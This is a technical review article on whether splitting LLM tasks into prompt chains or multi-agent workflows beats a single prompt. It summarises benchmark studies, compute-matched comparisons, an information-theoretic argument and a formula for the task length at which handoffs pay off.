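In 2022, a single prompt gave a model little room to reason. Zhou and colleagues had to fit their prompts into about 2,048 tokens, and the model imitated the short reasoning in their examples. A reasoning model can now break up a problem, try several approaches and correct mistakes within one call, so it does much of what early prompt chains added.

Some recent tests of prompts that spell out the steps show very small gains. *RVG-Bench* (2026) tested 15 audio-visual models on finding the part of a video that a query referred to. Their average score for overlap with the correct time span was 26.5 with a direct prompt, 26.9 with chain-of-thought and 27.0 with a two-step prompt. On queries that required multi-step reasoning, the average was 19.5 with the direct prompt and 20.7 with the two-step prompt.

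Reasoning models can still fail when one prompt contains many problems. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) gave models several unrelated problems at once, using only problems that the same model had solved alone in all three attempts. Claude Opus 5 at medium reasoning effort lost about 7 points of accuracy when given ten questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. All seven open models they tested also lost accuracy.

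Almost all the responses fitted within the context window, so lack of space was not the cause. The models were reasoning less about each problem. If T(k) is the number of thinking tokens a model spends on a problem in a group of k, then approximately

T(k) / T(1) = k^m

The median value of m across models and datasets was −0.54, which means that each problem in a prompt of ten gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. Short factual questions lost no accuracy because they need little reasoning, but models often failed problems that need long reasoning. The same kinds of problems were also the ones that lost accuracy when the researchers instead cut the reasoning short externally.

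Separate calls prevent this loss but use more tokens, sometimes with almost no gain in accuracy. On the full GPQA-Diamond set, putting six questions in each prompt cut tokens per question by an average of 61% and accuracy by 10.5 points. Claude Opus 5 wrote only 18% fewer tokens and lost only 0.9 points. Li and colleagues also tried grouping problems by how well accuracy held up when they shared a prompt. With this grouping, Claude Opus 5 used 24% fewer tokens on GPQA-Diamond than when it solved every question alone, and its accuracy was almost unchanged.

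### Chains against single prompts

Li and colleagues' problems were independent, so no call depended on another's output. When subtasks depend on each other, handoffs can reduce accuracy by more than splitting raises it. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in 21 open models of 1 to 24 billion parameters, using 200 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks. In their main chain of four calls, the first call lists the quantities in the problem and what must be found. Later calls turn the list into arithmetic expressions and an answer.

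In one version of the chain, each call saw only the previous call's output, and in the other, each call also saw the original problem. The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 problems that four of the models solved with each version and with a single chain-of-thought call.

| Model | Single call | Chain, previous output only | Chain, with original problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 79.5 | 15.0 | 55.5 |
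| Gemma 4 12B | 86.5 | 45.0 | 82.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 81.5 | 55.5 | 78.0 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 71.0 | 55.5 | 65.5 |

Across all the chains and tasks in the study, the version with the original problem beat the single call in only 127 of 444 comparisons and scored an average of 7 points lower. Every call had the same output limit, so the chain scored lower on average even though it could produce several times as much text as the single call. The limit also cut off some of the single call's answers, so the true gap may be larger.

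Bu and colleagues built these chains to measure lost information, and a developer aiming for the best result would probably build better ones. Their first call lists numbers, and a list such as "12, 3 and 5" leaves out which numbers to multiply. In a three-call chain with Gemma 3 12B, showing the original problem again helped by 36.5 points, but by only 7.0 when the model was told to keep the relationships between the quantities. Adding text with a similar layout but nearly all its words blanked out did not help, so the later calls needed the content of the problem, not just a longer prompt. Both benchmarks are mathematical, and the loss was smaller in a small test on a letter-joining task.

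*Prompt Chaining in Practice* (Lazarev, 2025) reports the opposite result for the task of writing a digest of a month's education research. One call groups the papers into five themes, a separate call summarises each theme, and a final call assembles the section. The alternative was a single prompt containing all these steps, which Lazarev had refined over several rounds. The single prompt failed in three of six runs. Twice the model stopped after summarising the themes, and once it wrote about the wrong subject.

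Lazarev gives the chain a success rate of 100% but ran it only once, and a chain that fails half the time would have a 50% chance of the same result. The final prompts also differed, since the chain presented one paragraph per theme while the single prompt had to merge the themes into one analysis. On ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, the chain scored 0.507 against an expert's report, and the single prompt's three successful runs averaged 0.486. Lazarev does not name the model and did not give the two methods equal computation, as the chain needed seven calls for a section. The study documents a real weakness of long prompts but gives almost no evidence about how reliable the chain is.

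*EffGen* (2026) also reports a large gain. On research, analysis, coding and cross-disciplinary tasks, Qwen2.5-7B's average success rate rose from 62.5% with a single-step prompt to 86% with a chain of three or four steps. However, the model is small and lacks built-in long reasoning, the chain made several times as many calls, and the developers were testing their own framework.

Some of the clearest gains come from giving part of the work to an ordinary program. Narasimhan (2026), in *Less Is More*, had models answer questions about Java code with Joern, an analysis tool that has its own query language. The test compared three designs on 20 questions, each run three times. In the first, the model wrote the query directly, with documentation and examples in the prompt. In the second, it filled in a structured form, which a program turned into a query. In the third, an agent with five tools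 worked for up to ten steps. The table shows the percentage of runs with the right result.

| Model | Direct query | Form plus program | Tool agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43.3 | 58.3 | 25.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0 | 55.0 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.7 | 35.0 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0 | 35.0 | 15.0 |

Technical failures ruined most of the agent's runs with Llama 3.3 70B, so Narasimhan left them out. With Qwen 2.5 72B, the agent used eight times as many tokens as the form on average and solved no question that the form could not. It reached the step limit without an answer in 8 of 60 runs. The direct prompt was a reasonably strong baseline because the model had up to three attempts and could correct its query after an error message.

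The form had a built-in advantage because Narasimhan wrote a program that covered all 20 questions. Grading was also stricter for the agent, which had to write out its findings as text. A looser standard raised the agent's score with Qwen 2.5 72B to 35%, still below the direct query's score. These models date from 2024, so the agent may not score as low with current ones.

The winning design's success shows that it helps to remove a step that requires exact syntax. It is not evidence for long chains, because the design usually made only one model call. The smaller models gained less because 35% to 47% of their runs failed, mostly from filling in the form incorrectly.

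*Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) found a similar effect across nine models, from one with half a billion parameters to Claude Fable. Once a program handled the other parts of the job, all nine were equally accurate at choosing the right operation. Naming an unlabelled shape could not be simplified this way, and scores still ranged from 67% for the smallest model to 100% for Claude Opus and Fable.

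### Several agents against one

Besides a single prompt, another serious alternative to a chain is now one agent that can use tools and read error messages. Recent studies often compare such an agent with a group of agents. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for programs that come with a proof of correctness. The model writes both the program and the proof, and the proof-checking language Lean tests whether the proof is valid.

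In the single-agent version, the agent revises its work after each error message for up to 32 turns. It gets 16 independent attempts, and the task counts as solved if any of them succeeds. In the split version, the system turns the unproved parts into separate goals and gives each to its own agent. An agent that considers its goal impossible to prove can ask for a change to the program. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on two benchmarks.

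| Model | Verina, single agent | Verina, split | Clever, single agent | Clever, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.6 | 57.7 | 53.8 | 46.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6 | 57.7 | 32.8 | 34.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3 | 51.9 | 59.6 | 41.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.1 | 66.7 | 62.1 | 57.8 |

Splitting helped only Gemini 3 Pro, by about two points or less. The other three models scored between 4 and 19 points lower with it. The split version could use up to 1,024 turns per task (128 agents with 8 turns each), compared with 512 for the single agent, so a lower turn limit does not explain its losses. The two versions may have differed in how many turns they actually used.

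Splitting looked better on harder problems. Models often failed to write and verify the sorting algorithm Heapsort as a whole. After the researchers divided it by hand into three routines and wrote a precise specification for each, Claude Opus 4.5 in the split system completed all three, using 357 agents. For two other difficult sorting algorithms, the same approach verified two of the three routines. People made the first and perhaps most important split, so this success does not show that a model could have planned that split.

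In a separate test with GPT-5, the split system also kept improving for longer within one run. It made about 1,200 model calls before starting a second run became a better use of further calls than continuing the first. The single agent reached that point after only 22 calls.

Results can also vary with the task when the model stays the same. In *MiroFlow*, Su, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 as a single agent and as a main agent that passes subtasks to specialised ones. The multi-agent setup scored higher on 200 questions from BrowseComp, which tests searches for hard-to-find information (68.3% against 63.9%). It also scored higher on 200 questions from the academic test Humanity's Last Exam (42.0% against 40.6%), a difference of about three questions. The single agent scored higher on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks (74.8% against 71.9%).

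Su and colleagues think the single agent won on GAIA because each step depends heavily on earlier ones. Mistakes can pass from agent to agent, while a single agent can see the whole history. They support this with case studies, but did not test it by varying the dependence between steps. They also did not match the computation used by the single agent and the group. In a related test on GAIA, each agent had its own turn limit, so the group had more turns in total but still finished slightly behind. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) compares designs across a set of benchmarks, because a gain on one may hide losses on others.

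Splitting a task can cost more even when a simpler design produces the same result. In *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026), Claude Opus 5 translated scientific code with a multi-agent workflow and with a simple loop. The loop produced the same deliverable for about 40% of the cost, in about the same time per file. The comparison used only one run of each design, so the exact saving is uncertain.

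### Which tasks gain from splitting?

Splitting is safest when the parts of a task are independent. *ChunkRank* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on questions about documents, giving it either the whole text in one call or one chunk at a time, with a program keeping the first answer found. When one passage contained the answer, the two methods scored about the same and read about the same number of tokens. Chunks scored 36.0 and the single call 35.0 on one set of 100 questions, and 59.0 and 57.0 on another. On 400 questions that required combining facts from different passages, the single call scored 55.1 and the chunks 34.6.

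The case for splitting is stronger when the input is too long for one call. In *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026), Claude Sonnet received whole PDF files, and its accuracy fell from 57.4% for documents of 50 to 75 pages to 14.8% for those of 125 to 150 pages. Most of the drop came from requests that exceeded the size limit and returned no answer, whose share rose from 8% to 68%. Accuracy fell less in pipelines that gave the model only selected parts of the document. This advantage disappears if the whole document fits and the model reads it well.

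Splitting may also help when a prompt contains many instructions, though the evidence is thinner. In two of Lazarev's failed runs, the model did the early steps but omitted the last one, an error that a separate final call makes less likely. Roegiest and Chitta found that adding detailed instructions to their single prompt did not improve accuracy in seven of eight comparisons. Their best chain used similar instructions in both calls and did better on two questions. But its first call also let the model reason in writing, so the study cannot show how much dividing the instructions contributed.

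Splitting a task does not supply knowledge the model lacks. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) tested questions that require several facts from memory. The model answered directly, in one call with the sub-questions listed, or in a separate call for each sub-question. Splitting did not fill the gaps, although it helped models abstain when they lacked the answer. Roegiest and Chitta faced a related problem with force majeure clauses, because contracts describe utility failures in many different ways. Splitting alone brought no gain, but adding a long definition to the prompt raised accuracy by about two points.

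A split works best when the builder can state exactly what the next step needs. In the last-letter task, each step needs the string so far and the next word. On the word problems that Bu and colleagues used, later calls did better when they included the original problem as well as a list of numbers than when they included only the list.

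## Does the gain survive when the single prompt gets the same computation?

When researchers give a single call as much computation as a whole chain, the chain's advantage on short reasoning questions usually disappears, and the single call often scores a few points higher. But an expert-designed workflow that split up one financial task raised GPT-5's accuracy from 57.0% to 96.5% at a similar cost, although an ordinary program did part of the work.

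### Extra calls help even without splitting

A single prompt can use as much computation as a workflow if the model thinks for longer before it answers, or if a program runs the prompt several times and picks the most common answer (self-consistency). Both methods often raise accuracy, so comparing a workflow with one quick call can't show how much of the gain came from splitting the task.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) illustrates the problem with results from *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025). In a debate, several copies of a model answer the same question, read each other's answers and then answer again. Over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single run averaged 67.0% and a debate among five agents averaged 71.5%, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a vote over the five agents' first answers scored 74.7%. Taking extra samples and voting had raised accuracy by almost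 8 points, and the debate then lowered it by about 3.

The vote is a fair comparison for the debate because it used only part of the debate's computation. Comparisons this fair are rare. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources that can differ between two systems: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples, and calls to tools or verifiers. No experiment can equalise all six. For example, if a chain and a single call use the same number of thinking tokens, the chain still uses more tokens in total because its prompts repeat the question and the earlier outputs.

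The audit therefore counts a workflow's gain as real only if the workflow outscores a baseline that used at least as much of the chosen resource. It rules the gain out if a baseline scored equally well without using more of that resource.

Applying the rule to tokens means working out how many single samples a workflow is worth. For a debate with K agents and T rounds, in which each agent reads the others' latest messages, the number is

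k = KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

where r is the share of a sample's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. The first term counts the calls, and the second counts the messages that agents read from each other. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, a debate costs as much as 20 samples. Counting the same way for a chain of n workers, each of which reads the original prompt and all earlier outputs, gives n + n(n − 1)r/2. A chain of four workers then costs as much as seven samples.

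### The information argument

Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect a single call to do at least as well as a chain. In their three-step argument, Y is the correct answer, C is the full context of a single call (including its reasoning so far), and M is the messages that reach the last step of a chain.

1. The earlier steps of the chain wrote M from C, perhaps with some randomness. M is therefore a function of C.
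2. Processing a text can't add information about the answer. In symbols, I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I(Y; X) is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. This is the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory.
3. Suppose someone has found the best possible way to answer from M. A reader of C could write the same messages from C and then answer in the same way, with the same errors. So the lowest error rate that any reader can achieve from C is no higher than the lowest from M:

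P_e(C) ≤ P_e(M)

In the ledger example, a reader with all six entries could write the first worker's note, set the first three entries aside and continue from the note. If the note left out hold H1, that reader could still look it up, but the second worker could not.

The argument assumes that the reader uses the context perfectly. P_e is the error rate of the best possible reader, but a language model may overlook a fact in its prompt or fail to draw a conclusion from it. For example, a column of figures determines its sum, but a model that has to answer immediately will do better if the prompt also includes the sum.

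Tran and Kiela state this premise and consider what happens without it. If a model in effect reads only a damaged version of C, as might happen with a very long prompt, the theorem no longer determines whether that version or M holds more information about the answer. A chain whose messages pick out the right facts could then outperform the single prompt.

The theorem also has limited relevance to their own experiment, because every worker in the chain and the aggregator receive the original question. The questions come without documents, so both designs have the same outside information, and an ideal reader would do equally well with either. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi makes a similar point about information arguments in general, noting that a real model can improve by using more computation on the same text, so only an experiment can show which design makes better use of a given number of tokens.

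### One thinking budget for both designs

Tran and Kiela tested four models on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions whose answers each require several facts. From MuSiQue they kept only the "four-hop" questions, which require four linked facts. The models were Qwen3-30B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

Both designs had the same total thinking budget, set at values from 100 to 10,000 tokens. The single call could use all of it, while the chain divided it equally among its workers. Neither had to use the whole budget. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the eight combinations of model and question set, and includes debate for comparison.

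| Thinking budget (tokens) | Single call | Sequential chain | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

At 1,000 tokens, the single call scored higher in all eight combinations. The gap was largest for the Llama model on MuSiQue, at 40.7% against 32.0%, and smallest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at about one percentage point on each question set. Two models were also tested on reworded questions, in case they had memorised the originals, and the single call still scored higher.

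The open models also used fewer thinking tokens in the single call. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the Llama model averaged 519 thinking tokens per MuSiQue question in a single call and 788 in the chain. Debate scored within a point of the single call at the two largest budgets, but it used far more thinking tokens. With a budget of 10,000, Qwen3-30B averaged 4,465 per MuSiQue question in a debate and 1,462 in a single call.

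At 100 tokens the order reverses, and the chain leads by 7.4 points. Tran and Kiela attribute this to a budget too small for useful reasoning in either design, but their token counts suggest that the chain led because some models used more tokens with it. Most of the lead comes from the Gemini models, which can exceed the requested budget. On FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.8% with the single call and 65.4% with the chain, but Google's API reported an average of 84 thinking tokens for the single call and 281 for the chain. With the two open models, which kept to the limit, the chain led by only about 2 points.

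Gemini's reported thinking-token counts are also unreliable at larger budgets. With a requested budget of 10,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported 1,687 thinking tokens for a single call on MuSiQue but displayed only about 359 tokens of reasoning. The researchers could therefore match only the requested budgets of the chain and the single call. If the displayed text is the better measure, the mismatch favoured the chain, since at a budget of 1,000 Gemini 2.5 Pro displayed about 693 tokens in the chain and 390 in the single call.

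When Tran and Kiela removed the limit altogether and compared five Gemini versions on MuSiQue, the two designs scored within 0.3 points of each other with four of the five models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the newest, scored 49.1% with the single call and 48.9% with the chain, so the chain's additional calls did not improve its accuracy.

The chain lost elsewhere, apparently because its reasoning often drifted away from the question. On MuSiQue at 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 265 of 1,175 questions correctly with both designs, 124 with only the single call, 72 with only the chain, and 714 with neither. The chain's reasoning mentioned about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single call's. This breadth sometimes led to an answer that the single call missed, but drift was more common.

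In 23 of the 124 cases, the correct answer appeared in the chain's reasoning but not in its final answer. Keeping those answers would have closed less than half of the 52-question gap, so lost information explains only part of it.

### What happens when the reasoning is damaged

To test the premise that a model uses its context perfectly, Tran and Kiela had Qwen3-30B write its reasoning on MuSiQue questions, corrupted part of that reasoning, and then had the model answer from what was left. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when they replaced a share of the tokens with random ones.

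| Tokens replaced | Single call | Sequential chain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 22.9 |
| 30% | 24.3 | 21.7 |
| 50% | 23.1 | 22.3 |
| 70% | 20.0 | 22.5 |

The chain also scored about one point higher when 70% of the words were blanked out. It was never clearly ahead when words were deleted or up to 30 irrelevant sentences were inserted.

The crossover fits the prediction, but it is weak evidence for chains. The question stayed intact, so the test does not simulate a long or messy input. The chain also overtook the single call mainly because the single call got worse, losing 6 points between no damage and 70% damage while the chain lost 0.4. The chain did almost as well with most of its reasoning turned into random tokens, so that reasoning was probably contributing little even when intact.

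The study covers only short questions that models answered from memory, without tools. Each model also graded its own answers against the correct ones, using the same instructions for both designs. Results could differ for tasks with long inputs or subtasks that need different tools.

### What stronger baselines do to published gains

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected 516 multi-agent configurations from nine studies, including Tran and Kiela's, to see how often a weak baseline accounts for a reported gain. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system beat a single call that always picks the most likely next token. In 53 of these, the lead disappeared when the baseline was instead a vote over several samples. Many of those 53 leads were small, and only 15 were larger than chance would readily explain.

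The multi-agent systems scored an average of 4.2 points lower than sampled or budget-matched baselines. They did not beat the baseline in 74% of 474 comparisons. Based on the audit's estimate of chance variation, they were clearly ahead in 35 comparisons and clearly behind in 171.

These averages do not represent the whole field, because six of the nine studies were designed to question multi-agent systems and one study supplies 180 of the 516 configurations. Much of the collection also concerns debate, in which every agent works on the whole question, unlike in a subtask chain. Under the audit's definitions, a series of calls counts as one system thinking for longer if each call reads only the task and the earlier outputs in the series. The audit identifies 48 such comparisons, all from Tran and Kiela's sequential chain, and excluding them changes the average only from −4.2 to −4.5 points.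 The audit is therefore good evidence that weak baselines exaggerate gains, but it provides little evidence about chains.

One of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiments is more relevant to handoffs. Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the best of four candidates from a list of criteria. A single call with all the criteria chose correctly 92.5% of the time, using 777 tokens. In the split version, five agents each received the same four criteria, which favoured a wrong candidate, and two of the other six, which favoured the right one. After three rounds of discussion, the agents chose correctly in 18.2% of 200 cases, below the 25% expected from guessing, and used 23,604 tokens.

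The agents often failed to pass on information, which then could not affect the other agents' choices. In just 6% of cases, every agent mentioned all the criteria from the split set that it alone had received. The task is artificial and the model small, but the context really was divided, as the information argument assumes.

### Agents that act and use tools

Many practical tasks require a model to act, observe the result and decide what to do next. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on such tasks. In the first kind, the agents worked independently and a program joined their outputs. In the second, a central agent divided the task and combined the results. In the third, the agents debated. The fourth combined central direction with messages between agents. None of the four is a fixed chain, though the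 second comes closest.

The study tested nine GPT-5, Gemini and Claude models on six benchmarks, in 260 configurations. The table shows average success rates in percent and the relative change from the single agent for the worst and best kinds of team.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent | Best team | Relative change, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | +57% to +81% |
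| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8 | 34.7 | −35% to +9% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9 | 66.4 | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4 | 35.0 | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 52.2 | 51.1 | −15% to −2% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 | −70% to −39% |

The largest relative gain was 80.8% (28 points in absolute terms), for central direction on Finance Agent. The largest relative loss was 70.0% (40 points), for independent agents on PlanCraft. The results for command-line work and software repair are less certain because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

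The financial tasks divided into independent parts, so one agent could look at news and regulation while another looked at company filings and a third at operations. In PlanCraft, each action depends on the state that the last one left. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and finished. A centrally directed team split the recipe, an inventory check and the crafting among three agents, although only the crafting agent did anything necessary. The gain on finance is therefore evidence for splitting work into parallel parts, and the PlanCraft result is evidence against dividing a short sequence that one agent can easily follow.

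It is unclear how well the study equalised computation. Kim and colleagues gave all designs the same limit on total steps and report equal totals of reasoning tokens. But they also report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent and 21.5 for the centrally directed team, although the two had almost the same overall success rate (46.6% and 46.3%). These reports can both be right only if the second token count includes text that the first leaves out, such as messages between agents. If the teams did use more tokens in total, their losses are stronger evidence against them, and the extra computation could explain part of their gain on finance.

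Teams also tended to stop helping once the single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. This is the most robust result in the study's statistical model, but it has exceptions. On Workbench, the best team did slightly better than the single agent, which already succeeded on 62.9% of tasks. On Terminal-Bench, teams gained almost nothing even though the single agent succeeded on only 34.4%.

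Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for centrally directed agents. They estimated these factors from the tokens in each run's log, as a measure of the extra work caused by coordination failures. The factors are not ratios of failure rates, since independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of only 1.18. The 17.2-fold figure also does not measure how errors grow along a chain, because the independent agents never read each other's work. In the statistical model, the amplification factor had no significant effect on success by itself.

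### Automatic workflows and an expert's split

A team or chain might do worse than a single prompt only because its design doesn't suit the task. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six frameworks that choose agents, roles or whole workflows automatically. They compared these frameworks with five-sample self-consistency on science questions, mathematics, coding and web research, using GPT-4o, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

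With GPT-4o, the vote beat all six frameworks on all four benchmarks. With GPT-5, it won on three and lost on mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where the best framework scored 38.2% and the vote scored 33.9%, but the framework cost eleven times as much. At least one framework beat the vote in six of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark with results. Picking the best of six frameworks after seeing the results inflates the frameworks' performance, but the published score for the vote is also the best of several.

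In the coding results, the size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. On SWE-bench Lite with GPT-5, the best framework, DyLAN, scored 56.0%, which is 12 points above a single call (43.9%) but slightly below the vote (57.1%).

Some frameworks ended up doing little more than voting. Half of the 14 workflows that AFlow produced ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. In DyLAN, which gives agents different expert roles, agents running on GPT-5 all agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases. These results count against automatic design more than against splitting tasks.

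Jwalapuram and colleagues then built a task that should suit being split into subtasks. Each of its 588 problems gives daily share prices for several companies and the trades of two to six investors. Every investor has bought or sold shares in the same company but has not yet completed the trade. The model must find the dates on which each investor could complete the trade at a target profit or loss, then name the investor with the earliest or latest such date.

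The researchers designed a workflow for this task by hand. One call reads the problem and returns, in a fixed format, the investors' names, the target and the rule for choosing a winner. For each investor, an extractor then finds the relevant trades and prices, and a calculator, given only those figures, works out the profit so far and the price still needed. A Python program passes data between steps, runs each investor's steps in parallel with the others' and makes the final comparison.

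The table shows the percentage of correct answers and the total cost in dollars.

| Model | Single call | Vote of five | Expert split | Cost of vote | Cost of split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 22.1 | 22.6 | 170 | 245 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18.9 | 26.1 | 36.1 | 15 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 48.5 | 57.0 | 96.5 | 478 | 555 |

Extra computation cannot explain the result for GPT-5. The split cost 16% more than the vote and scored 39.5 points higher, while going from one sample to five added only 8.5 points. The best automatic framework scored 6 points higher than the vote and cost almost twice as much. The result is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the single call had all the information it needed and GPT-5 did not make full use of it.

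It is less clear which part of the design produced the gain. The Python program did the final comparison without error, and the vote was taken without such a program, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classifies the result as a case of unmatched tools. The experts also knew the solution procedure in advance and built it into the workflow. Separate calls may have helped too, since Li and colleagues found that models reason less about each problem when several share a prompt. The study did not test a single prompt with the same list of steps and access to Python, which would help separate these causes.

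Shorter prompts are another possible cause of the gain, but the study's figures for prompt length conflict. Jwalapuram and colleagues report an input of more than 50,000 tokens in one place and an average of about 4,300 in another. If the lower figure is right, GPT-5 made mistakes on prompts that fit easily into its context window.

GPT-4o gained nothing from the same workflow. Its accuracy was 22.6%, no better than the roughly 25% expected from naming one of the investors at random. Jwalapuram and colleagues attribute this to persistent mistakes in finding the figures and calculating with them, which meant the Python program compared wrong results.

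## At what task length does splitting start to pay?

Splitting starts to help when a long context would cause more errors than the handoffs add. The task length at which this happens depends on how quickly a model's accuracy falls as its context grows, and for some models and tasks splitting may never help. In an experiment where a small model kept a ledger, splitting the work across a chain of fresh agents already helped at 20 transactions, the shortest length tested. For models that handle long contexts better, splitting should start to help only on longer tasks.

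### A formula for the break-even length

Anchan and Sen compare a single-context agent with a chain of fresh agents. The single-context agent becomes less reliable as its context grows. The chain avoids that decline but can lose information at each handoff.

To compare the two effects, Anchan and Sen express both as log-loss. If a step fails with probability ε, its log-loss is

g = −ln(1 − ε)

When a step's failure probability is small, its log-loss is almost equal to it, so a 2% failure rate is a log-loss of about 0.02. Log-losses add across steps, and if they total G, the whole task succeeds with probability e^(−G). Like the product rule for success rates, this assumes that steps fail independently and that every step has to be right.

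In the simplest case, log-loss rises in a straight line with the context load c:

g(c) = g₀ + λc

The comparison then depends on four quantities:

- λ is the log-loss that each extra token of context adds to a step.
- k is the number of tokens that each step adds to the conversation.
- s is the length of the handoff note in tokens.
- h is the handoff loss, meaning the log-loss that comes from starting with a note instead of the full history, apart from any effect of context length.

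Suppose first that each agent in the chain does only one step. If the task description has c₀ tokens, the single agent has c₀ + kt tokens in its context at step t, and a fresh agent has c₀ + s + k. The single agent's extra log-loss at that step is

λ(c₀ + kt) − λ(c₀ + s + k) = λ(k(t − 1) − s)

The first step is the same in both designs. Adding up the extra log-loss from step 2 to step L, and subtracting h for each of the L − 1 handoffs, gives the chain's total advantage:

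D(L) = (L − 1)(λkL/2 − λs − h)

The chain is ahead when the second bracket is positive, which happens when L is greater than 2(h + λs)/(λk). The crossover depth, the smallest number of steps at which the chain wins, is therefore the integer part of that expression plus one:

L* = ⌊2(h + λs) / (λk)⌋ + 1

Anchan and Sen illustrate the formula with a ledger in which h is 0.02, λ is 0.000005, k is 400 and s is 300, values they chose as plausible but did not measure. The expression comes to 2 × 0.0215 / 0.002 = 21.5, so the crossover is at 22 transactions.

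In this example, the single agent fails on about 1% of transactions at the start, 5% at the 22nd and 19% at the 100th. Each later agent in the chain fails about 3% of the time, including the effect of the handoff. The single agent is therefore more likely to fail than the chain on each transaction from the twelfth on, but the chain fails more often on the early ones and doesn't catch up overall until the 22nd. At that length, either design completes only about 52% of ledgers without an error.

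Handing off after every transaction is wasteful. If each agent does m steps, the handoff loss is spread over those steps and costs h/m per step. The growth of the context within each agent's conversation costs about λkm/2 per step. For long tasks, the sum of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives

m* = √(2h / (λk))

For the example ledger this is √20, or about 4.5, so each agent should process four or five transactions. The table applies the same numbers to a ledger of 100 transactions.

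| Transactions per agent | Handoffs | Ledgers completed without error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 49 | 11.9% |
| 4 | 24 | 16.1% |
| 5 | 19 | 16.2% |
| 10 | 9 | 12.1% |
| 20 | 4 | 5.0% |
| 100 (single agent) | 0 | 0.002% |

Giving each agent more transactions also moves the crossover to shorter tasks. With five transactions per agent, the chain in this example is ahead starting at 8 transactions instead of 22.

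### When splitting never wins

If a model's accuracy does not depend on its context load, λ is zero and the failure curve is flat. A fresh agent gains nothing from its short context, and each handoff can still lose information. A single agent is therefore at least as good at every task length, whatever the group size. This agrees with the information argument of Tran and Kiela, who assume that a model uses its context perfectly.

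When the curve is nearly flat, the crossover comes at a longer task length. If λ in the example were ten times smaller, one-transaction agents would start to do better at 202 transactions instead of 22, and the best group size would rise to about 14.

For splitting to help, the total saving over all the steps an agent does must exceed the loss from a handoff. In one of Anchan and Sen's numerical examples, the curve rises and then levels off, so a fresh context saves at most 0.163 on a single step. Each handoff loses 0.204, so agents that do one step each never outperform a single agent. Agents that do two steps each can save more than 0.204 over both steps with only one handoff, and they outperform a single agent on every task of 28 steps or more.

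A fresh context also can't help much if the model often fails even with a short prompt. Anchan and Sen suggest this is why GPT-4o gained nothing from the expert-designed workflow for share trades.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) presents an earlier theory that also includes limited contexts and messages that lose information. It treats the context window as a hard limit on how many messages an agent can read, and Liu, Kong and Pei tested it only in simulations. In Anchan and Sen's version, accuracy declines gradually as the context window fills, so a chain can outperform a single agent long before that agent's window is full. Anchan and Sen also tested theirs on a language model.

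### The ledger experiment

The test used gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting, with up to 512 tokens of output per transaction. A single agent processed 100 ledgers at each of three lengths: 20, 50 and 100 transactions. A chain of agents, each handling five transactions, processed the same ledgers.

Anchan and Sen first measured how the single agent's failure rate varied with context load. The table shows the percentage of steps that failed in seven of their twelve load ranges.

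| Context load (tokens) | All transactions | Without fees | Without fees or cut-off answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 4,000–6,000 | 7.1 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| 8,000–10,000 | 11.2 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| 13,000–16,000 | 18.5 | 12.9 | 10.4 |
| 20,000–25,000 | 29.4 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
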